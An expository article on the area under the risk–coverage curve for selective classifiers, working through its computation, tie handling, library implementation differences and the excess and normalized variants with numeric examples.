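# The area under the risk–coverage curve and its normalized variants

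## What a risk–coverage curve shows

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is a performance measure for systems that may decline to answer. Such systems are useful when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Examples include a classifier that reads medical scans and passes the unclear ones to a doctor, and a language model that sometimes replies that it does not know. Machine-learning researchers call this setting selective prediction, and they use "selective classification" and "classification with a reject option" for roughly the same setting. These systems can usually make fewer mistakes by answering less, so their error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much they answered. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the fraction of inputs answered, and AURC summarizes the curve as one number.

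### Moving the threshold

A selective system has a predictor that produces an answer to every question, a confidence score for each answer, and a threshold. The system gives its answer if the score reaches the threshold and declines otherwise. For an image classifier, the usual score is the largest of the network's class probabilities, known as the softmax response, but any number can be used. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying every score and the threshold by ten changes none of the decisions.

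In this example, a system answers ten questions, seven of them correctly, and we sort its answers from most to least confident. Each row below shows the result of setting the threshold at that answer's score. The last column is for a different ordering of the same ten answers, discussed later.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk, ideal ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
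| 1 | 0.98 | correct | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | correct | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | correct | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.84 | correct | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.77 | correct | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.71 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.62 | correct | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.55 | correct | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers the system accepts. With the threshold at 0.77 it accepts six of ten, so coverage is 0.6. Selective risk is the average loss among the accepted answers only, and if every wrong answer costs 1 and every correct answer 0, that is simply their error rate: one wrong answer in six, or 0.17. In symbols, let ℓᵢ be the loss on answer i, and let gᵢ be 1 if the system accepts that answer and 0 if it declines. Over n questions,

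coverage = (1/n) Σ gᵢ  and  selective risk = Σ ℓᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ.

The denominator of the risk shrinks as the system declines more inputs, and much of the later argument about AURC arises from this.

As the threshold falls, the system accepts one more answer at a time, or several at once if their scores are tied, and each step adds a point to the curve. At the right end the system accepts every answer, so the selective risk equals the base error rate regardless of the confidence scores (in the example, 0.3, or one minus the base accuracy of 0.7). Curves for two confidence scores on the same set of answers therefore always meet at the right end. At the left end the system accepts very few answers, so the risk can change sharply from one point to the next. With a single accepted answer the risk is either 0 or 1, and with none it is undefined.

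*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the risk–coverage curve for the softmax response of a deep network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On 10,000 separate test images, the risk was about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 at half coverage. That means roughly 300 errors among the 5,000 images the network would accept and 2,600 among the 5,000 it would decline. The score therefore carries information about where the errors are, but nearly half of the declined answers were correct.

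### Why risk can rise as coverage falls

The CIFAR-100 curve falls steadily as the threshold goes up, but on the ten-question curve selective risk doubles from 0.17 to 0.33 between coverage 0.6 and coverage 0.3. This happens because the three answers that drop out are all correct, while the wrong answer with confidence 0.93 is still accepted. More generally, declining a batch of answers raises the selective risk whenever the batch has a lower error rate than the answers that remain accepted.

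In 1970, C. K. Chow, the engineer who introduced the reject option, held that the error rate falls monotonically as the rejection rate grows. His optimal rule assumes that the system knows the exact probability of each class. Every answer the system declines is then at least as likely to be wrong as any it keeps, so declining more answers cannot raise the average risk of the rest. Real systems only estimate these probabilities, so their risk can rise as they decline more. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between error and rejection when the probabilities contain errors.

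Chance also produces bumps in the curve. An answer with a 60% probability of being right is more often right than wrong, and removing a right answer from a finite test set slightly raises the risk, even if the ordering is the best possible. A small rise near the left edge, where the risk is computed from only a few answers, is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the ordering. A rise that persists over hundreds of answers is much less likely to be due to chance, and probably means that the system makes a cluster of mistakes with high confidence.

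### The random and the ideal ordering

Two reference curves help in reading an observed one. The first is the expected curve when confidence scores are random. Every accepted set is then a random sample of the answers, so its expected error rate equals the base error rate and the expected curve is flat, at 0.3 in the example. The curve from any single random ordering fluctuates around that line, mostly at low coverage. A curve that lies above the line over much of its length comes from a score that tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

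The ideal ordering places every correct answer above every wrong one. As the threshold comes down, the system accepts only correct answers until it runs out of them, so the selective risk is zero until coverage equals base accuracy. From there on each further answer is an error. With base accuracy a and coverage c, the curve is

risk = 0 for c ≤ a, and risk = (c − a)/c for c > a,

which reaches 1 − a at full coverage. In the ten-question example the risk stays at zero up to coverage 0.7 and then goes to 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. For the CIFAR-100 network the corner is at 0.71.

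Geifman and colleagues describe this curve as the best achievable "in hindsight". Putting the answers in the ideal order requires knowing which ones were wrong. A score available beforehand can at best sort answers by their probability of being wrong, and an answer with a 90% chance of being right will sometimes be wrong while one with a 60% chance is right. Some of the gap between an observed curve and the ideal one is therefore unavoidable with any confidence score, and the curve does not show how much.

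### Ranking quality

How well the confidence score places correct answers above wrong ones is its ranking quality. The usual summary is the failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. (AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. Here the two classes are the system's right and wrong answers.)

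The example has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Two correct answers rank above the first mistake, five above the second and seven above the third, so 14 pairs are in the right order and the failure AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. A random ordering has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and the ideal ordering has an AUROC of 1.

Base accuracy and failure AUROC together do not determine the curve. If the three mistakes are at ranks 5, 7 and 8 instead of 3, 7 and 10, base accuracy is still 0.7 and the number of correctly ordered pairs is still 14 (4 + 5 + 5), so the failure AUROC is the same. But the selective risk is now zero up to coverage 0.4, where it was 0.25 under the first ordering, and at coverage 0.8 it is 0.38 instead of 0.25. Someone who means to accept only the safest third of answers should therefore prefer the second ordering, while someone who means to accept four fifths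 should prefer the first.

### Fewer errors, or errors ranked lower

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, say that selective classification is meant to prevent silent failures, which are wrong answers that the system accepts. A system can reduce these in two ways. It can make fewer errors overall, which lowers the right end of the curve and moves the corner of the ideal curve to the right. It can also rank its errors lower by confidence, which leaves the right end unchanged and lowers the curve to the left of it.

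These improvements are distinct in principle but hard to separate in practice, partly because changing the confidence method often changes the answers too. Averaging the outputs of several networks, for example, is a popular way to get better confidence scores, and it also tends to make the predictions more accurate. Traub and colleagues argue for judging confidence scores and answers together because a new confidence method often changes both.

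The other reason is that the failure AUROC can fall when a system improves. Suppose a new version of the system gets the last of the original ten questions right, at the same confidence of 0.40, and nothing else changes. Base accuracy rises to 0.8, and the curve changes only at full coverage, where the risk drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Two mistakes remain, at ranks 3 and 7, and 7 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the failure AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.44, which is worse than chance. It falls because the corrected error had been ranked well and the remaining two are ranked badly. A comparison on ranking quality alone would therefore favor the old version.

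A single number for the whole system has to combine accuracy and ranking, and the dispute over AURC is about how to combine them. A classifier with a base error rate of 0.10 and a useless confidence score has a risk of about 0.10 at every coverage. Compared with the CIFAR-100 network above, it is far better at full coverage (0.10 against 0.29) and worse at half coverage (0.10 against 0.06). Neither curve lies below the other throughout, so choosing between the two systems requires deciding how much each part of the coverage range counts. AURC averages selective risk over all coverages. Geifman and colleagues wanted to judge the confidence score and not the classifier, so they subtracted the area under the ideal curve. Traub and colleagues object that the remainder still depends on accuracy, and that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. They object to averaging selective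 risk, but not to reporting it at a single, fixed threshold.

### From Chow's reject rule to AURC

The idea of a machine that can decline to make a decision is much older than the risk–coverage curve. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading worn and noisy printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. He assigned weights to the consequences of the system's decisions, including rejection, and minimized the expected loss. His alternative criterion was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate, which amounts to finding the lowest achievable risk at one chosen coverage.

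Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three criteria: minimizing total cost with an explicit price for rejection, maximizing coverage under a cap on selective risk, and minimizing selective risk under a floor on coverage. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy. The system takes the answer with the lowest expected loss, accepts it if that loss is below a cut-off, and declines if it is above. If the loss equals the cut-off, the system may choose at random. The three problems differ in where the cut-off falls. This is a fair part of the reason for studying one curve, since a single ordering of the answers serves all three purposes.

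Researchers working on diagnosis from gene-expression data commonly assumed that the best classifier without rejection would also be the best with it. In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) plotted accuracy against the rejection rate, which is the risk–coverage curve rotated by 180 degrees, and found that the curves of different classifiers often cross. In one simulation with 50 training examples, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate without rejection and a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) about 85%, but the random forest was more accurate at a rejection rate of 50%. Nadeem and colleagues advised fixing either the accuracy one needs or the rejection rate one can tolerate, then using the plot to choose the best classifier at that level.

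El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk–coverage trade-off and defined both quantities in the form now standard. Their curve is more theoretical than the one used today, and it has risk on the horizontal axis instead of coverage. It marks the best trade-off that any learning algorithm could guarantee from a given number of training examples. They were especially interested in the end of the curve where the risk is certain to be zero. They showed that some coverage is attainable there when the set of candidate classifiers is finite, but for linear classifiers in general, some data distributions can force the system to decline every input.

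By 2018 researchers had proposed many competing confidence scores for deep networks, but Geifman and colleagues saw "no consensus" on how to measure them. One group had used the Brier score and the log-likelihood, which treat the scores as probabilities and penalize numerical errors in them, while another had used the area under the ROC curve. Geifman and colleagues thought it more productive to judge the ordering first and leave the conversion into probabilities to existing calibration methods. Selective prediction was a natural way to test the ordering, and they used the area under the empirical risk–coverage curve to measure how well it did.

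AURC's reliance on ranking alone is still contested. In *ECUASn*, which evaluates text-generating systems as well as classifiers, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) regard it as a major flaw that AURC does not penalize over- or underestimated confidence as long as the ranking is preserved. This objection matters when a user reads the score as a probability, but much less when the score is used only to decide which answers to withhold and the operator sets the threshold on labelled data.

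## Computing AURC from scored answers

To compute AURC, start with a test set of N answers, a confidence score for each, and the loss on each. Sort the answers from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top k answers for every k from 1 to N, and average the N error rates. If ℓⱼ is the loss on the answer at rank j, then

rₖ = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ)/k  and  AURC = (r₁ + … + r_N)/N.

The running example, ordering P, has seven correct answers and errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10.

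| Rank k | Answer | Errors in top k | Selective risk rₖ | What one error at this rank adds to AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0.2929 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0.1929 |
| 3 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0.1429 |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1096 |
| 5 | correct | 1 | 0.200 | 0.0846 |
| 6 | correct | 1 | 0.167 | 0.0646 |
| 7 | correct | 1 | 0.143 | 0.0479 |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 0.250 | 0.0336 |
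| 9 | correct | 2 | 0.222 | 0.0211 |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 0.300 | 0.0100 |

The ten selective risks add up to 1.532, so AURC is 0.153. The ideal ordering of the same ten answers has an AURC of 0.065. The two earlier orderings have the same failure AUROC, 0.67, but different AURCs. AURC is 0.201 with errors at ranks 3, 7 and 10, and 0.166 with errors at ranks 5, 7 and 8.

### What one error costs

An error at rank t belongs to the top k answers for every k from t to N, and it adds 1/k to the selective risk each time. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

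(1/N)(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N).

These are the numbers in the last column of the table. Each error's contribution does not depend on where the other errors are, so AURC is the sum of these contributions. For ordering P it is 0.1096 + 0.0336 + 0.0100 = 0.1532, as before.

In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive the same weights and show that, without the factor 1/N, the weights average exactly 1. They therefore describe AURC as a redistribution of the ordinary error rate, in which some errors count for more than one and others for less. So a score that orders the answers at random has an expected AURC equal to the base error rate, which is 0.30 here.

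An error's weight depends heavily on its rank. A top-ranked error weighs about ln N + 0.58 times the average, which is 2.9 times when N is 10 and 9.8 times when N is 10,000. An error in last place weighs only 1/N of the average. In ordering P, moving the error at rank 4 to rank 1 would raise AURC from 0.153 to 0.337, while moving the last error from rank 10 to rank 9 would raise it by only 0.011.

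For large N the sum 1/t + … + 1/N is close to ln(N/t). Since t/N is the coverage c at which the system first accepts the answer, the weight of an error is approximately

−ln c.

The weight −ln c equals its average of 1 at a coverage of about 0.37, so errors among the most confident 37% of answers count for more than average and later errors count for less. Integrating −ln c gives the most confident tenth of answers 33% of the total weight and the less confident half 15%.

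The top weight matters a lot in small test sets. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained networks to tell normal from abnormal cells in 917 images and tested them on five separate folds of about 183 images each. Their best single network had an average AURC of 0.0045. With 183 answers, an error in first place adds 0.032 to a fold's AURC, so one such error in one fold would more than double the five-fold average. Zhou and colleagues show that the formula is also a somewhat biased estimate of the population AURC on a set of that size.

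Traub and colleagues object to how heavily AURC weights the most confident answers. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) add in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the relative order of very confident answers usually means little.

### AURC as an average over coverages

Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In the ten-answer example, this means choosing one of the coverages 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 with equal probability and reading off the risk. One can also picture drawing a question at random and using its answer's confidence score as the threshold.

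The uniform distribution over coverages most naturally represents ignorance about how people will use the system, since nobody chooses a coverage at random. A researcher who proposes a new confidence score does not know which thresholds others will pick, and a result at one threshold may not hold at another. Traub and colleagues make this argument for measures that cover all thresholds. They compare it with ordinary classification, where sensitivity at one chosen specificity can be a misleading measure of a classifier's general ability.

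It is reasonable to average over many coverages, but the reasons for doing so don't favor the uniform average over other weightings. The uniform average gives the range from 0 to 0.1 the same weight as the range from 0.9 to 1, which many operators would not consider equally important. For example, a clinic that installs a classifier to reduce its workload gains little if the classifier answers only 5% of cases, however accurately.

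The choice of coverage range can reverse a comparison. Of the two earlier orderings, the one with errors at ranks 5, 7 and 8 has the better AURC. But for an operator who will always accept at least six of the ten answers, the average risk over coverages 0.6 to 1.0 is more relevant, and by that measure this ordering is worse, at 0.292 compared with 0.245 for the other.

The uniform average is thus most defensible for comparing confidence scores when the application is unknown. It is less useful when the operator already knows roughly how much the system must answer. It also fits badly when the error rate is capped, because coverage then depends on how good the system is, while the uniform average treats the two as independent.

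### Plain average or trapezoid

The formula above treats each selective risk as a bar of width 1/N. Another common method, the trapezoidal rule, joins the points of the curve with straight lines and computes the area underneath. The risk is undefined at coverage 0, so the lines run from coverage 1/N to 1, a width of 1 − 1/N. Only some programs divide the area by this width to get an average risk.

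*Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.risk_cov_curve*, from the LM-Polygraph library for estimating the uncertainty of language models, takes the plain average. *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.risk_coverage*, from the TorchUncertainty library for classifiers and other networks, gives the plain average in its documentation, but the code applies the trapezoidal rule and divides by the width of the coverage range. In the documentation's example, only the least confident of three answers is wrong, so the selective risks are 0, 0 and 1/3. Their plain average is 0.111, but the printed result is 0.083.

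The library can also plot the curve and print its area on the plot. The plotting code does not divide by the width, so the printed area does not match the value that the main function returns. The results for ordering P are as follows.

| Calculation | AURC of ordering P |
|---|---|
| Plain average (LM-Polygraph) | 0.1532 |
| Trapezoid divided by its width (TorchUncertainty, returned value) | 0.1535 |
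| Trapezoid, not divided (TorchUncertainty, plot label) | 0.1382 |

The first two values are nearly equal here, partly by luck. The rescaled trapezoid exceeds the plain average by

(AURC − (r₁ + r_N)/2)/(N − 1),

where AURC is the plain average, and in ordering P the numerator happens to be close to zero. The gap can never be more than 1/(N − 1), so with 10,000 answers it is at most 0.0001. Leaving out the division lowers the result by a fraction 1/N, which is 10% in this example and 0.01% with 10,000 answers.

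Such small differences can still be noticeable when AURC is very small. Albzour and Lam divide the trapezoidal area by its width, and warn that other definitions give slightly different values. With their fold size and error rates, the plain average would be higher by roughly 0.00007, which is 1 or 2% of the single network's AURC and about 3% of the 0.0022 they report for an ensemble of two networks. This does not affect their conclusion that the ensemble has about half the single network's AURC, since they computed both values in the same way, but it would matter to someone comparing their figures with a result from another program.

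### Where the curve starts and ends

Geifman and colleagues defined AURC with thresholds at the observed scores, where the system accepts an answer only if its score is strictly above the threshold. Under this definition, the system accepts nothing at the highest threshold, so the risk there is undefined. At the lowest threshold it still declines the lowest-scoring answer, so the average never includes full coverage. Setting the undefined risk to zero gives ordering P an AURC of 0.123 instead of 0.153. Geifman and colleagues cannot have intended this, because their curve for CIFAR-100 and their formula for the area under the ideal curve both include the point at full coverage. Accepting answers at or above the threshold, as in the formula at the start, removes the problem.

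Programs that use the trapezoidal rule sometimes add a point at coverage 0 so that the curve spans the whole range. They may give this point a risk of zero or the risk of the nearest point. The choice doesn't change the area for ordering P, because its top answer is correct. If the top answer is wrong, the two areas differ by 1/(2N), or 0.05 with ten answers. One implementation on Hugging Face uses the nearest risk when it adds such a point.

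### Scale, sign and loss

AURC values for good classifiers are small, so papers often multiply them by a constant. Geifman and colleagues multiplied their excess-AURC values by 1,000, while Zhou and colleagues multiplied their AURC values by 100. For CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, an entry of 4.78 in the first paper therefore means 0.00478, and an entry of 4.967 in the second means 0.04967. These are also different measures, since excess-AURC subtracts the area under the ideal curve. The Hugging Face code applies a scale factor inside the function, so a user who does not read the source may not notice it.

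The base error rate gives a quick check on the computed AURC. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, an unscaled AURC cannot exceed 1, and a useful confidence score will normally bring it below the base error rate. A value above that rate may mean that the score is poor or that the ranking is reversed. LM-Polygraph takes an uncertainty score, which is high for doubtful answers, while TorchUncertainty derives a confidence score from class probabilities. Passing confidence scores to a function that takes uncertainty scores reverses the ranking. For ordering P, this puts the errors at ranks 1, 3 and 7 and gives an AURC of 0.484.

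LM-Polygraph also has a "normalize" option. When it is off, the function averages the cumulative number of errors instead of the error rate. This average is 1.1 for ordering P, and it grows with the size of the test set.

The formula also works with losses between 0 and 1, which suit tasks such as translation, where an answer can be partly right. LM-Polygraph accepts graded quality scores, normalizes them, and subtracts them from 1 to get the loss. The rank weights stay the same, so a half-wrong answer at rank 4 of ordering P would add 0.055 to the AURC instead of 0.110. The AURC then depends on the grading scale as well as the ranking, so two values are comparable only if they use the same scale and normalization.

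Zhou and colleagues also compute AURC with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. This loss has no upper limit because that probability can be close to zero. It also depends on the probabilities themselves, so changing them can change AURC even if the order of the answers stays the same. In their experiments, estimates from small samples varied more with this loss than with the error rate.

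The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of integration rule. Albzour and Lam point out that AURC treats a missed abnormal cell and a false alarm as equally bad. Their ensemble missed 14 abnormal images and raised 11 false alarms, while the single network missed 10 and raised 21. At full coverage, the ensemble has the lower loss only if a miss is given less than 2.5 times the weight of a false alarm. In cancer screening, a miss probably deserves more weight than that. A weighted AURC could still be lower for the ensemble if it ranks its misses low enough in confidence, but the published areas are not enough to determine this.

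### Pooling several test sets

When the answers come from several folds or datasets, the evaluator can average the separate AURC values or pool all the answers into one list and compute a single AURC. These are different quantities. In Albzour and Lam, the average over folds was 0.0045 for the single network and 0.0022 for the ensemble, while the pooled values were 0.0072 and 0.0020. The ensemble's AURC was therefore lower by about half when averaged over folds and by 72% when pooled.

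They attribute the difference to the confidence scores, which they rescaled separately in each fold, so a score of 0.95 in one fold need not indicate the same reliability as 0.95 in another. Sorting the pooled list compares scores across folds, which a fold-by-fold calculation never does. The pooled value is the relevant one if a single threshold will apply to all the data. The average of the separate values is more informative if each dataset will have its own threshold, or if the folds come from separately trained networks and only one would be used.

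### Tied scores

So far every answer has had a different score, but ties are common in practice. For example, a score that counts how many of five repeated attempts gave the same answer can take at most five values. Rounding also creates ties. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 becomes exactly 1, so a network that gives many answers probabilities this close to 1 can produce a large block of ties at the top of the ranking, where the rank weights are greatest.

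AURC depends on how the sorting program orders tied answers. Suppose all ten answers in the example have the same score and the sort keeps them in file order. If the three errors come last in the file, AURC is 0.065, the value for the ideal ordering. If they come first, it is 0.629. Averaging over all random orders gives 0.30, the base error rate, which is the sensible result for an uninformative score.

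The correct rule follows from averaging over the random orders within each tied block. Suppose K answers with E errors rank above the block, and the block has m answers with e errors. After accepting j answers from the block, the expected selective risk is

(E + j·e/m)/(K + j), for j = 1, …, m.

These m values replace the selective risks computed from an arbitrary order, and AURC is still the average over all N ranks. Giving every error in the block the average weight of the block's ranks produces the same result.

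For example, suppose the answers at ranks 3, 4 and 5 of ordering P have the same score, one of the three is wrong, and the two answers above them are correct. The selective risks at these ranks become 0.111, 0.167 and 0.200, and AURC is 0.156. Keeping the file order would give an AURC from 0.128 to 0.187, depending on which of the three positions the error occupied.

This rule also describes something a real system could do. In the best strategy Franc and colleagues found for a fixed coverage, the system accepts answers scored exactly at the cut-off with whatever probability brings coverage to the target. With all ten scores tied and a target coverage of 0.4, it would accept each answer with probability 0.4, and its expected error rate would be 0.30.

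A different convention suits a system that must accept or decline a whole tied block. The empirical formula in Zhou and colleagues takes each answer's score in turn as the threshold and accepts every answer that scores at least as high. Every answer in a tied block therefore gets the selective risk at the end of the block. In the example with three tied answers, that risk is 0.200 at all three ranks, and AURC is 0.168. The result no longer depends on the file order, but it is not the average over uniformly chosen coverages, because such a system cannot accept only part of a tied block. The rank-based version of their formula agrees with this one only if there are no ties.

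The public implementations mostly let the sorting routine order tied answers. LM-Polygraph sorts on the score alone with Python's standard sort, which keeps tied answers in file order. Franc and colleagues also break ties by list position when computing AURC. TorchUncertainty sorts without specifying how to order equal scores. The Hugging Face code appears to merge tied answers into one point and draw a straight line across the block. This is better than using file order, but the expected curve within a block is generally not straight. In the three-answer example, the straight line gives 0.067 and 0.133 at ranks 3 and 4, where the expected risks are 0.111 and 0.167.

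The size of the effect depends mainly on where the tied block falls in the ranking. If the top 1,000 of 10,000 answers all have a score of exactly 1 and five of them are wrong, those errors add between 0.0012 and 0.0043 to AURC, depending on the file order. The correct contribution is 0.0017. For a classifier with a total AURC of a few thousandths, the difference could decide a comparison. Benchmark files often group questions by subject or difficulty, so file order may well be related to where the errors are. Someone who has to use an existing program can approximate the rule for tied blocks by shuffling the answers before each run and averaging the results over many shuffles. If the ties come from rounding, computing the scores in higher precision may restore the lost order.

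## Adjusting for base accuracy: excess-AURC and normalized AURC

An AURC of 0.05 can come from an excellent confidence score or a useless one. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and its confidence scores are random, the expected error rate is 0.05 at every coverage, so the expected AURC is also 0.05. If a classifier is right only 70% of the time but its scores put every correct answer above every wrong one, the AURC is again about 0.05. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) uses the same value to illustrate why AURC is a poor basis for comparing confidence scores across models or datasets.

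Excess-AURC (E-AURC) is meant to correct AURC for base accuracy by subtracting the area that the ideal ordering would have. Normalized AURC (NAURC) divides E-AURC by the expected E-AURC of a random ordering. Both depend on the ideal area, and the two formulas for it give different values on small test sets.

### The area under the ideal curve

Suppose a model gives N answers and has a base error rate of r, so it makes rN errors. In the ideal ordering the N(1 − r) correct answers come first and add nothing to the area. Once the system has also accepted i of the errors, its selective risk is i/(N(1 − r) + i). Geifman and colleagues sum these risks and divide by N:

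ideal AURC = (1/N) Σ i/(N(1 − r) + i), for i = 1, …, rN.

For ten answers with three errors, the risks are 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. They add up to 0.647, so the ideal AURC is 0.065.

On a large test set an integral can replace the sum. Let x be the number of accepted errors divided by N, which runs from 0 to r:

ideal AURC ≈ ∫₀ʳ x/(1 − r + x) dx = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The fraction equals 1 − (1 − r)/(1 − r + x). The 1 integrates to r, and the second term integrates to the logarithmic term. For r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.050. When errors are rare, the result is close to r²/2.

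The two values for ten answers differ because the sum treats each selective risk as a bar of width 1/N, with the height the curve reaches at the bar's right-hand edge. The ideal curve rises from zero at coverage 0.7 to 0.3 at full coverage, so the bars extend above it. This adds about half the total rise times the width of one bar, or r/(2N), which is 0.015 here and close to the actual difference of 0.014. The difference soon becomes negligible as N grows. On 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, Geifman and colleagues got 0.04802 from the sum and 0.04800 from the integral.

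E-AURC is the observed AURC minus the ideal AURC. Ordering P, with errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10, has an AURC of 0.153, so its E-AURC is 0.088 if the ideal AURC is calculated with the exact sum and 0.103 if it is calculated with the integral. The exact sum is the better match for an AURC computed as a plain average, because it gives the ideal ordering an E-AURC of zero. With the integral, the ideal ordering of these ten answers would have an E-AURC of 0.014.

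A program that uses the trapezoidal rule should apply the same rule to the ideal curve. For ordering P, the trapezoidal area, not divided by its width, is 0.138 for the observed curve and 0.050 for the ideal one, and the difference is again 0.088. The easiest way to keep the two areas consistent is to run the same AURC function twice, the second time with the losses as the uncertainty scores. The second run sorts the answers from smallest loss to largest, and it also gives the right ideal area for graded losses, where an answer can be half wrong and the formulas in r do not apply.

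### What subtraction leaves behind

Geifman and colleagues introduced E-AURC to allow "meaningful comparisons" across problems. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) use it for a similar reason in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, to compare confidence across models and training methods.

A random ordering provides a simple test of this claim. Random scores are equally uninformative on every model, so a measure that isolates the quality of the confidence score ought to give them the same value everywhere. The expected AURC of a random ordering is r, and subtracting the ideal area leaves

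E-AURC of a random ordering ≈ −(1 − r) ln(1 − r),

which varies a great deal with accuracy. The table gives values from the integral formula. Its last column is for an informative score that separates right from wrong answers equally well at every accuracy: any threshold that accepts a share t of the correct answers accepts a share t² of the wrong ones. A threshold that keeps half of the correct answers, for example, keeps a quarter of the errors. The failure AUROC of this score is always 0.67.

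| Base accuracy | AURC, ideal ordering | AURC, random ordering | E-AURC, random ordering | E-AURC, score with AUROC 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| 70% | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.132 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.50 | 0.347 | 0.193 |
| 10% | 0.670 | 0.90 | 0.230 | 0.156 |

When accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, the E-AURC of the random ordering grows sevenfold, and that of the informative score grows nearly eightfold. At 95% accuracy, subtracting the ideal area removes only 0.001 from the random ordering's AURC of 0.05, because the ideal area is roughly proportional to the square of the error rate, while the random area is proportional to the error rate itself. E-AURC is therefore almost equal to AURC for accurate models with weak confidence scores. E-AURC also doesn't always rise as accuracy falls. For the random ordering,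 it peaks at 0.368 when accuracy is about 37% and decreases below that.

Small examples show the same problem. If a model makes one error in ten answers, a random ordering has an expected AURC of 0.10 and the ideal ordering has an AURC of 0.01, so the random ordering's expected E-AURC is 0.090. Ordering P, which comes from a 70% accurate model, has a failure AUROC of 0.76 and an E-AURC of 0.088. By E-AURC, then, a fairly good confidence score on a 70% accurate model is about as bad as a useless one on a 90% accurate model.

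E-AURC is at most about 0.69, although Geifman and colleagues describe it as a unitless measure between 0 and 1. This bound is the maximum over r of the E-AURC for the worst possible ordering, which ranks every error above every correct prediction and scores about −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

According to Cattelan and Silva, Galil and colleagues' study of 523 image classifiers showed that E-AURC remains highly sensitive to the error rate. Traub and colleagues agree, and attribute the problem to the shortcomings of AURC itself. Subtraction is probably the larger cause. When a model makes few errors, the area between a random and an ideal ordering is small, whatever weight the measure gives to each rank, and subtracting the ideal area does not widen that range.

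None of this matters when the confidence scores being compared belong to the same answers, because the ideal area is then constant and a difference in E-AURC equals the difference in AURC. Hashimoto and colleagues make some comparisons of this kind. Their method, kNN-UE, adjusts a text classifier's confidence according to how close the text is to its nearest training examples and how many of them have the predicted label. It multiplies all the class scores for a text by one factor, so the predicted class stays the same. On IMDb film reviews, its E-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, was 7.97, compared with 10.60 for the unadjusted softmax response. That gap is due only to how the two methods rank the answers by confidence. Label smoothing had 14.52, but it trains a new network on softened labels, and that network makes different mistakes, so part of this gap could be due to accuracy.

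### Dividing by the random ordering

Cattelan and Silva's remedy is to divide E-AURC by the expected E-AURC of a random ordering:

NAURC = (AURC − ideal AURC)/(r − ideal AURC).

The ideal ordering has an NAURC of 0, and a random ordering has an expected NAURC of 1 at every accuracy. For ordering P, the NAURC is 0.088/(0.300 − 0.065), or 0.376, so the confidence score achieves 62% of the reduction in AURC that the ideal ordering achieves over a random one. Using the integral instead of the exact sum would give 0.412, so the choice of formula matters here too if the test set is small.

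An NAURC above 1 means that the ordering is worse than random, as measured by AURC. NAURC has no fixed upper limit. The worst ordering has an NAURC of about 2 at 50% accuracy, 2.4 at 70% and 4.1 at 95%.

Dividing E-AURC by the distance between random and ideal AURC makes gains on different models easier to combine. A reduction of 0.02 in E-AURC is 41% of that distance at 95% accuracy but only 6% at 50% accuracy, so an average of E-AURC gains would mostly reflect the less accurate models. Cattelan and Silva average NAURC gains instead. They count losses, and gains of 0.01 or less, as zero, reasoning that a developer can easily check whether a new score beats the softmax response and keep the softmax response if it doesn't. This makes sense for choosing among methods when that fallback is available, but the average doesn't measure how much harm a method does where it fails.

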